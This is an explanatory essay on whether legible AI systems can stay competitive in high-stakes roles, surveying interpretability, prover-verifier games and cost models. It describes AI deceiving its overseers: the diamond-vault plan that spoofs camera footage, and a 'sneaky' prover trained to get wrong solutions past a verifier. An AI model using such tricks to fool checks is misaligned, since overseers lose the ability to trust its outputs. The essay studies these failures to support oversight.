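# Legible AI systems in a few high-stakes roles: can they stay competitive there?

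## What is a legible AI system, and why keep it for a few roles?

A legible AI system is built so that people, or a checker they trust, can follow and verify its model of the world, its reasoning or its outputs. Developers train an opaque system for performance, without requiring that anyone can follow how it works. Most capable systems in use today, including large language models, are opaque. A legible system usually performs worse than an opaque one, or needs more computing power to perform as well. This disadvantage is called the legibility tax. One proposal assumes that nobody will accept the tax everywhere, so it would require legible systems only in a few roles, where an untraceable error would do the most damage, and leave all other work to opaque systems.

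Electricity grids show why the choice is hard. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, a trade-press report of July 2026, describes a keynote by Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory at a federal summit. He said that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather creates billions of plausible scenarios, and that operators analyse only a handful. His teams train models on voltages, power and frequency to learn how a grid responds, instead of solving the physics again each time. He claimed speedups of up to a thousandfold, and said that studies for connecting new data centres, which now take months or years, could finish in minutes. These are a developer's own figures, but they explain why such models are attractive.

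Suppose one vendor offers a grid operator a learned system of this kind that also recommends switching actions. A second vendor offers a slower system whose internal variables are the ones engineers already use, such as line loadings and reserve margins, so every recommendation can be traced back to them. The opaque system may well do better in an ordinary week, but the case for the legible one rests on unusual weeks. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the policy research organisation RAND, includes a warning that an AI could make harmful decisions on its own, that there might be no way to understand its reasoning or fix the problem, and that it could act erratically in an emergency that its training data barely covered. In RAND's simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more operators acquired AI, because the operators without it struggled to make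 sense of their neighbours' moves.

An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider deployment, so opacity is a commercial problem too.

### Internals, reasoning and outputs

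People use "legible" for three different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A system has legible internals when its internal variables correspond to human concepts, so that an engineer can inspect its state and see what it represents as true. Ordinary neural networks lack this property, largely because of superposition. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can store more features (recognisable properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which does little harm as long as most features are rarely active. As a result, a single neuron seldom represents a single feature. Researchers have responded either by extracting features from finished networks or by designing architectures that discourage superposition. Such architectures can store fewer features, which is one plausible source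 of the legibility tax.

Legible internals give an overseer some ability to predict how a system will behave. A guest on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said that someone who understands a system's mechanism can reason about where it will work or fail in new situations, while someone who doesn't can only try it out and guess. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that looking inside a model might also let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Developers currently discover each jailbreak by trial.

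With legible reasoning, the system writes out its steps in ordinary language, so an overseer without special tools can dispute a premise or stop a bad plan before the system acts. But the text may have little to do with the decision. *Limits to legibility* describes the same problem in people: one process reaches a conclusion and another produces a presentable argument for it, so refuting the argument doesn't change the conclusion. IBM's Watson, for example, recommended a chemotherapy drug to treat a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cited a study of the drug's efficacy, although the drug is used only when the cancer has spread there. That mistake was obvious, but Santa Clara University's *Beyond explainability* concludes more generally that explanations supplied after the fact make false outputs easier to trust. Reasoning that a system writes before it answers is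 more likely to be the real cause of the answer, though the order alone doesn't prove that it is.

Checking outputs places the fewest demands on the system itself. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a simple program can verify each line whether a person, a legible system or an inscrutable network wrote it. The overseer can be much weaker than the system it checks. A grid operator might let a fast opaque model search through a million switching plans, then run the slow physics-based calculation on the one plan it proposes. This works wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and it protects only against the faults that the check covers.

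### Ontology mismatch and latent knowledge

An output can pass its check and still be disastrous. The best-known study of this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure then looks for sequences whose predicted footage people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person judges only the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, therefore scores as well as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

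The predictor must still represent the swap in some form to have forecast the footage correctly. Information that the model has but the people lack is called latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report it honestly.

An obvious method is to attach a question-answering component, the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's internal state into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly, so the training data doesn't favour either one, and they differ exactly when a plan is good enough to fool people. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training even favours the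 simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

How hard the translator's job is depends on the gap between the AI's concepts and ours. In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's concepts do not correspond to human ones. Some gaps are easy to bridge. If a person tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad, while the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, a short program can convert the second into the first. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's internal structure is neither a finer nor a coarser version of anything a person would recognise as a concept. They add that the translator may have to grow more complex as the predictor grows, whereas a simulation of a person stays the same size. If so,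 beyond some scale a preference for simple solutions in training would select the simulation over the translator.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to require the system to model the world in human concepts from the start. It then has a variable for the diamond's location that people can understand without a translator. The same work contains the main theoretical reason to expect this to be expensive. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its prediction error and keeps whatever structure predicts best. People extend their concepts by experiment and argument, through changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should gain the same knowledge for the same effort. They suggest that a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less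 to train than a model able to explain why a given protein folds as it does. In the worst case, even a search for the best world model that people could adopt might return one with no place for "diamond" or "robber".

This argument shows that a gap is possible but not how large it would be. Christiano and colleagues allow that either process could be more efficient for any given kind of knowledge. They deliberately look for worst cases, with one side proposing a training method and the other trying to construct any situation in which it fails. They were also unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. The gap probably varies a good deal by field. Grid engineers have a physical vocabulary that already predicts well, so a system confined to it may lose little, while for protein folding the human vocabulary may be what limits performance. Christiano and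 colleagues hoped to avoid most of the penalty by leaving the predictor as it is and finding an honest reporter with only a small amount of extra computation.

### Competitive at what?

Whether a tax is too high depends on what the developer and the user need. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers these needs separately. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated both as conditions that any safety proposal has to meet, because a safe system that nobody uses has the same effect as doing nothing.

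A method can meet one condition and fail the other. Hubinger assessed "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns to model people. It might be cheap enough to train. In his view, whether it performs well enough depends on what people want from it. It could be very useful for finding cures for diseases or new materials, but close to useless for helping to align the next AI system, that is, to make it pursue what people intend, because alignment work requires thinking about people. He reached similar conclusions about a system trained for one narrow domain and about "microscope AI", in which people study what a trained model has learned and make the decisions themselves.

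Performance competitiveness therefore depends on the job as well as the system. A legible system may be hopeless as a general assistant but adequate for setting reserve margins. Training competitiveness also depends on the system's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a model legible multiplies its training cost by ten. A narrow model that costs $50,000 to train would then cost $500,000, which its vendor could recover from a few customers. A general model that costs $500 million would cost $5 billion, and its developer would probably lose its place to a rival that skipped the expense.

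### The proposal and where it comes from

Logan Riggs, an interpretability researcher, states the idea plainly in a short forum post, *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026). He would use general black boxes for low-stakes work, such as verifiable mathematical proofs and some code, and narrow, robust models for high-stakes work, such as banking, the electric grid and medicine. He argues that people would buy interpretable models even if they were ten times less efficient, because task-specific models are so much smaller than general ones that the lost efficiency would be tolerable. He expects that regulators could require such models once they exist. He would also accept large opaque training runs as a first step, after which developers would distil particular tasks into interpretable models.

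Riggs calls a model "interpretable" only if a developer can debug it cleanly and make strong claims about its robustness. This standard applies to the model's internals, so a readable explanation would not meet it. He also concedes that no one yet knows how to build such models, and he gives his own research direction a 40% chance of fully solving the problem. The proposal therefore describes a market for a product that does not exist yet.

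His dividing line also conflates how high the stakes are with how hard the work is to check. A black box can safely produce a verifiable proof, however important the theorem, because anyone can check the proof. Legible internals would be worthwhile for work that is both high-stakes and hard to check.

The idea of treating AI differently depending on the stakes predates the post. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* recounts how Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has spent much of her career arguing for models that are both transparent and accurate. In a statement on the website of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Rudin asked regulators to rule out black boxes for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, such as bail and parole, unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be built. Her rule covers tabular data (records in rows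 and columns) with uncertain outcomes, where she holds that there is often no accuracy penalty. Riggs goes further, since he would accept a large penalty. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) reports that Babic and others take a related position, accepting a black box as it stands when it is reliable enough and the stakes are not that high, but treating high-stakes medicine differently.

*Beyond Explainability* (2025) divides the work differently. It finds that the systems that are both reliable and explainable are mostly simple models or low-stakes ones, such as linear regression for managing inventory, while deep learning systems can be reliable without being explainable. On that view, an operator should validate an opaque system thoroughly and use it where performance matters most, which is often where stakes are highest. The disagreement is over whether testing can cover the cases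 that cause the damage. It often can when a task has many similar cases and quick feedback, but testers have very little to work with for a once-in-decades grid emergency.

Riggs's examples all belong to critical infrastructure and services, but the same reasoning suggests two other roles. One is overseeing other AI systems, because an overseer whose own judgements nobody can check only moves the vault problem up a level. The other is alignment research, where a flawed result could carry into every later system. Neither role fits his word "narrow" well. An overseer may need to understand whatever the system it oversees understands, and Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI suggests that alignment research needs a fairly general system.

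Each of these roles raises two separate questions. The first, displacement, is whether opaque systems would replace the legible ones. This can happen openly, when a utility buys the faster product, or in practice, when the legible system formally keeps its place in the control room but the staff follow an opaque system's advice. The second, sufficiency, is whether keeping legible systems in the role would prevent the harms people fear, given that opaque systems do everything else. A law might keep a legible system on the grid for decades but do nothing to stop an opaque system elsewhere from attacking it.

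## How much does legibility cost at present?

Published estimates of the legibility tax range from nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power. The range is wide because researchers have measured the effects of different properties, so an average would be misleading. A model whose answers are easy to check loses some accuracy, or needs a second model to rewrite its answers. A model whose internals people can follow needs far more compute to train and to run. For some predictions from tables of data, a model a few lines long does about as well as a complicated one.

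### Checkable outputs

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before this training, but were slower and less accurate after it. Their judgement suffered most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where a reviewer would be most useful.

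To keep the answers checkable, the researchers used a prover-verifier game, building on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be right. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
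- Soundness: no prover from the same model family, even one trained to deceive, can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

The verifier gives solution z to problem x a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Completeness requires v = 1 for everything the helpful prover writes, and soundness requires v = 0 for every wrong solution that any prover could write. The researchers prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Language models cover only some of these functions, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so the experiment aims for approximate versions of both conditions.

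Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for each player, so that prover and verifier never train on the same problem.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
3. The prover trains against this verifier. A prompt gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
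4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models return to their starting weights, the new solutions join the verifier's examples, and the next round begins.

The reward rule puts convincingness before correctness. Suppose the helpful prover writes two solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3 and 1 (invented numbers), for an average of 2. The first is one point above average, so it earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second is one point below average and earns −1 even if it is right. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that under that rule the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about errors.

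Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and far more of them were correct. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The legible model therefore gave about twice as many wrong answers, which is a large loss on school mathematics.

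The 20-point gap depends on the set-up. The prover was still improving in later rounds, so part of the gap may reflect the amount of training. The relative size of the two models also matters. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute worked. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were not very legible. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier its own size, though they could not rule out poor tuning at either extreme.

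Their evidence also covers only a narrow kind of legibility. The contractors had 45 seconds to check each school mathematics solution, and a specialist with a day might cope well with text that they could not follow. The contractors also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but the researchers warn that the pilot study behind this result had design flaws. Finally, the training needs problems with known answers, which are available in mathematics but not in much of the work for which people want oversight.

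### Translating an opaque solver's answers

Kim and Lee at KAIST thought the tax might come from requiring the prover in the original game to both find the right answer and express it in a form the verifier accepts. They instead trained one model, the solver, only for correctness and then kept it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution in a checkable form, keeping the same final answer.

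The game then has three players. A faithful translator tries to write a convincing proof of whatever answer the solver gave. A sneaky translator tries to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and is given the right answer so that it can avoid it without solving the problem. The verifier tries to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator has to keep it but loses reward if the verifier finds the proof more convincing than average. This penalty is important because a translator rewarded for making every answer persuasive would make the solver's mistakes harder to catch.

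Kim and Lee used a solver and a translator of 7 billion parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network) and a verifier of 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems they report the following accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older way | 22.3% |

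The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the accuracy loss almost vanished. The design largely guarantees this, because a translator that copies the final answer can't lose much accuracy, however poor its explanation. The important question is whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and the evidence on that is thin. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often the verifier rejects the 43% of answers that are wrong, which is its purpose.

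The 22.3% also needs care, because it comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, on much smaller models than OpenAI's. It is a far larger loss than the drop from 80% to 60%. Kim and Lee suggest this may be because their single prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. If that caused much of the loss, letting the prover think first might recover some of the accuracy without a separate translator.

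A translator also adds work that an accuracy table doesn't show, because it has to be trained and every answer then needs a second model the same size as the solver. In this experiment the translator could write as much text as the solver, which could double the amount generated. For many uses that would still be a small drawback compared with a 20-point loss of accuracy. Formal proofs would make the learned verifier unnecessary, but few tasks outside mathematics and some software allow them.

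### Readable reasoning

The translator preserves accuracy by letting the solver reason in any form that produces right answers, legible or not. The translation only has to support the same answer. Readers can verify that answer just as well, but they learn little about why the solver chose it or whether it considered something worse along the way, because the translation is another explanation written after the fact. Kirchner and colleagues had themselves suggested separating a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from its proof of correctness. That would remove the conflict between accuracy and checkable outputs, but also the pressure to keep the chain of thought readable.

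The OpenAI experiment shows how quickly readability can decline without such pressure. The starting model wrote legible solutions because it had learned from human derivations, but a few thousand steps of reward for correct answers made them harder to follow. By about 8,000 steps, its solutions had grown so long that they hit the length limit, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, go through reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, so reasoning that reads like ordinary prose today may not stay that way. Its readability depends on how developers train the model, including whether they accept lower accuracy to protect it. The grade-school experiments can't show how much accuracy a frontier model would lose.

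### Legible internals: weight-sparse transformers

Legibility costs much more when people want to follow the computation itself. The best-developed attempt at this is the weight-sparse transformer. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and their weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit gradually during the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections,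 a network has less room for superposition.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. The remaining parts form a circuit, and a smaller circuit should be easier to understand. At equal overall prediction error, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Removing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the models did depend on those parts.

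The researchers could explain some behaviour in full because the circuits were small. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the quotation mark's type to the place where the string ends. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

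A second circuit shows why someone might want a legible model. It tracks how deeply lists are nested so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. The researchers found that it does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers had found a failure by reading the mechanism, before any test exposed it. Advocates of legible systems want this benefit for power grids and hospitals, but this example only concerns brackets.

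Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Better engineering might remove part of this overhead. For example, many neurons end up doing nothing, and the current method explores possible patterns of connections inefficiently. Another part comes from the hardware. The chips that train AI models get most of their speed from units that multiply full blocks of numbers, and these units can't make good use of nonzero weights scattered irregularly through a matrix. The researchers conclude that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that training an interpretable frontier model this way will not be feasible.

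Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In more complex tasks, some concepts remained spread across several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for research.

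They also tried a use of sparsity that takes less compute, training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Learned maps, called bridges, translate between the internal states of the two models. When the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the quotation type and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in another task. A sparse model that covered only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, would take far less compute than a sparse replacement for the whole model, but the dense model's other behaviours would remain opaque.

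### How much of a sparse model can people read?

Small circuits for hand-picked tasks don't show how much of the rest of the network people can understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights over ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose short rules describing those places. One weight, for example, affected predictions when the current word was "import" or "from".

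The researchers test a rule by removing a weight and measuring how much the model's error rises. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of this increase, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that succeed by applying nearly everywhere. The researchers then tried each rule on text that had not been used to write it. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

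| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a set of texts. Between them, sparsity raised the robust share about sixfold. The other two models also differ in training data, so the gap between 15.0% and 0.4% can't be attributed to sparsity alone. An interpretation can easily look good on the examples that suggested it. In the first column, more than a tenth of the weights in the dense models appeared to have a simple description, but almost none of those descriptions held over ten new samples.

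Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Those weights may still be meaningful, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and so couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound on what the method could find. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The bigger limitation is that a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, and an engineer would need both to certify a system. The hundredfold to thousandfold overhead therefore currently yields a model that is much easier to study than a dense one, but most of it still has no verified explanation.

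### Cheaper architectures

Other designs are less legible but lose less performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys five families of models built to be easier to interpret. It treats interpretability as a matter of degree and concludes that none of the five yet makes a model's computation completely understandable. One family limits how many earlier words each attention head can draw on. Researchers can apply this limit to an already trained model, and its performance stays close to the original. The flow of information between words becomes easier to trace, but the rest of the network remains as dense as before.

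Their survey also describes how complexity can escape a constraint on one part of a network. The SoLU activation function makes neurons compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppresses the others and tends to specialise in one concept. More neurons became interpretable, but other concepts stayed mixed together in the weak signals, which a later rescaling step amplified again. A design can therefore seem to gain legibility with little loss of performance because the complexity has moved to a part that nobody inspects.

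Riggs's proposal to reserve interpretable models for high-stakes work is based on tensor networks. An ordinary network contains switches that turn on or off depending on the input, so its weights alone don't determine what it will do. A tensor network removes the switches and builds the computation from multiplication and addition. For example, it replaces the usual layer with one that multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Researchers can then apply linear algebra to the weights and draw conclusions about every possible input, whereas a study of activations covers only the inputs that someone tried.

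One experiment suggests that such networks can perform nearly as well as standard transformers, contrary to the usual objection. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and compared how much data each needed to reach the same prediction error. Replacing the ordinary layers made almost no difference. Replacing attention as well raised the data requirement by about 4%, although that version also had about 10% more parameters. Riggs personally estimates that, overall, such networks perform between 15% worse and 10% better than a standard transformer.

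A worst-case penalty of 15% would be tiny next to a factor of 100, but there is little evidence for the estimate. Standard attention ran much faster in his tests because it had specially optimised software, and he corrected for this by assuming that the two versions took equal time per step. At a smaller size the tensor versions did much worse, which he attributes to settings that others had tuned for standard transformers at that size. He hasn't checked how the gap changes with scale. If the tensor versions scaled 50% worse, he would not expect anyone to deploy one as a frontier model.

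More importantly, his experiment measures the capability lost by using an architecture that may be easier to interpret, not the capability lost by making a model legible. Nobody has yet shown that people can follow these 500-million-parameter networks. The number of terms in the underlying formula grows exponentially with the number of layers, so listing them one by one is infeasible. In reply to a reader, Riggs wrote that training for interpretability, which he regards as the real goal, would reduce capability further. The 15% is best read as the loss from the architecture alone, with the additional loss from that training still unknown.

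### Predictions from tables of data

Legibility reduces accuracy least where the inputs already mean something to people. Rudin argued this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her best-known example compares COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with a short list of rules that a computer found in data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it by hand and point out a mistake in the record.

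Rudin's other example is from credit. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO helped run a competition to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted a model that needed no separate explanation, and reported that its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point from that of the best black boxes.

Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. Many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on a given table of data, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can understand. Noise can also limit how accurate any model can be. If people with identical records often go on to behave differently, a simple model may already be close to that limit, leaving a more complex one little to gain.

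The same reasoning limits the claim. Each column in a criminal record has a meaning that people chose, while one pixel in an X-ray or one reading from a thousand voltage sensors means little alone. With such data, a model has to construct its own concepts, which brings back the problem of ontology mismatch. Rudin also accepts that good interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, so equal accuracy doesn't mean equal development cost. Models with similar average accuracy can also make different errors. A rule list and a black box might be right about the same number of defendants but disagree about many of them, so the choice between them would still matter to those people.

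### What is missing at frontier scale

None of these studies measures the legibility tax on a frontier model. The translator experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, and Riggs's test used one with 500 million. The sparse models become hard to interpret at tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The prover in the OpenAI study came from a stronger model family, but it was solving school mathematics.

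Applying a small-scale figure to larger models requires an assumption about how the tax grows. If the factor for sparse models stayed between 100 and 1,000, the invented training costs from the earlier example would rise from $50,000 to between $5 million and $50 million for the narrow model, and from $500 million to between $50 billion and $500 billion for the general model. But a constant factor is a guess. Christiano and colleagues' argument about concepts that people lack is a reason to think it could rise with capability, while the better results from larger sparse models give some reason to hope it could fall.

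The compute estimates also omit human labour. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and each circuit handled a task as simple as closing a bracket. Running a power system involves many behaviours, some of which appear only in combination. Automated methods such as the rule-writing pipeline could reduce the labour, but someone would then have to check their explanations, and no published estimate of the overhead includes that work.

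Designs are also hard to compare because researchers test the legibility of each one differently. A useful experiment would train a sparse model, a tensor network and an ordinary transformer on the same data to the same prediction error, then put all three through the same tests, such as circuit size, the share of weights with a robust explanation, and whether engineers could predict failures they had not yet seen. The compute each model used would then show how much a given amount of legibility requires. The tasks would also have to change to suit the reserved roles, since the evidence so far comes from school mathematics, Python code, children's-style stories, web text and tables of personal records, and none of it from switching decisions on a grid or the review of another AI system's work.

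## Which roles can carry the extra cost?

A system that costs a hundred times as much to run would be hopeless as a chatbot that answers millions of cheap questions a day. For a decision that an organisation takes twice a year, the same multiple might be too small to notice. Whether people can afford legibility therefore depends on the role as much as on the size of the tax. A role is a good candidate for a legible system if it passes four tests:

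- It involves few decisions, so the extra cost of each one adds up to little.
- A single error can cause a very large loss.
- People who can follow the system can prevent some of those errors.
- The system has to meet a fixed standard, and does not have to beat another system.

### The extra compute in total

Suppose that opaque systems do all the work at first, and call the compute they use 1. The reserved roles take a share s of it. A legible system needs k times as much compute as an opaque one for the same work. Once legible systems take over the reserved roles, those roles use sk, and everything else still uses 1 − s. The total is

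1 − s + sk = 1 + s(k − 1).

The table shows the result for some invented values.

| Share of compute in reserved roles (s) | Cost multiple (k) | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 20% | 10 | 2.80 | 180% |
| 2% | 100 | 2.98 | 198% |
| 100% | 10 | 10.00 | 900% |

When k is 10, making every system legible would raise total compute tenfold, while reserving 2% of the work for legible systems would raise it by 18%. To keep the increase at 18%, the reserved roles could take only about 0.18% of all compute when k is 100, and about 0.018% when k is 1,000, the upper end of the estimate by Gao and colleagues for weight-sparse models.

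A role's share of compute, s, may have little to do with its importance. Choosing between switching plans on a power grid probably uses a tiny part of the world's computing power. Overseeing other AI systems could use a lot, because the work grows with the amount of activity to watch. If an ordinary overseer used one unit of compute for every four used by the systems it watched (an invented ratio), oversight would take 20% of the total, and a legible overseer that needed 10 times as much compute would nearly triple that total.

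Training costs complicate the test of few decisions, because a developer has to recover them from the decisions the system makes. In the earlier invented example, the cost of training a narrow model rose from $50,000 to $500,000. If one utility used the model for 5,000 decisions over its lifetime, the extra training would cost $90 per decision. If a hundred such utilities shared it, the extra training would cost 90 cents per decision. A role with few decisions at each organisation is therefore easier to supply when many organisations need the same system.

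### One buyer's choice

Each organisation compares the systems on offer and pays only for its own, so the extra cost of a legible system may deter buyers even if society could easily afford the total.

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 decisions a year with an AI system (all numbers here are invented). The opaque system costs $1 per decision and the legible one $10, so the legible one costs $9,000 more a year. With the opaque system, the operator has a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that does $100 million of damage. With the legible system, staff catch some errors in time and the chance falls to 0.05%. The extra $9,000 a year therefore cuts expected damage from $100,000 a year to $50,000.

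Now suppose the operator would bear only a tenth of the damage, and customers, neighbours or taxpayers would bear the rest. The legible system would then save the operator $5,000 in expectation, which is less than the extra $9,000 it costs, so the operator would pick the opaque one, even though the legible system would still be worth buying for society as a whole.

In general, a legible system pays for itself when

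nd < b × Δp × L,

where n is the number of decisions a year, d is the extra cost of each, b is the share of the loss that the buyer bears, Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of failure and L is the size of the loss. In the example, the buyer must bear at least 18% of the loss for the legible system to pay. A buyer that bore all of it would need only a small improvement in safety, from 0.1% to 0.091% a year. The cost multiple matters as well. If the legible system cost $100 per decision, the extra $99,000 would exceed the $50,000 saved, and the purchase would barely break even if it removed the risk entirely.

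With 10 million decisions a year and the same yearly risk, the legible system would cost an extra $90 million to prevent $50,000 of expected damage. No buyer would accept that, and neither would a government acting for everyone. The extra cost is still $9 per decision, but the expected savings fall from $50 per decision with 1,000 decisions to half a cent with 10 million, because the same risk is spread over more decisions. If each of the 10 million decisions were as dangerous as each of the original 1,000, the legible system would still be worth its price, but few activities that risky would continue at such a scale.

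*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same difference without the arithmetic. People can regularly make mistakes in low-stakes decisions without serious consequences, but even one false alarm or missed case may be too many when the stakes are high.

Buyers often bear only part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully and so has little reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Insolvency limits a wealthy firm's liability only in large catastrophes, but those are the events for which people want legible systems. Smaller losses can exhaust a small firm's assets. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal services are often young and short of funds, and many limit their liability in their terms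 of service.

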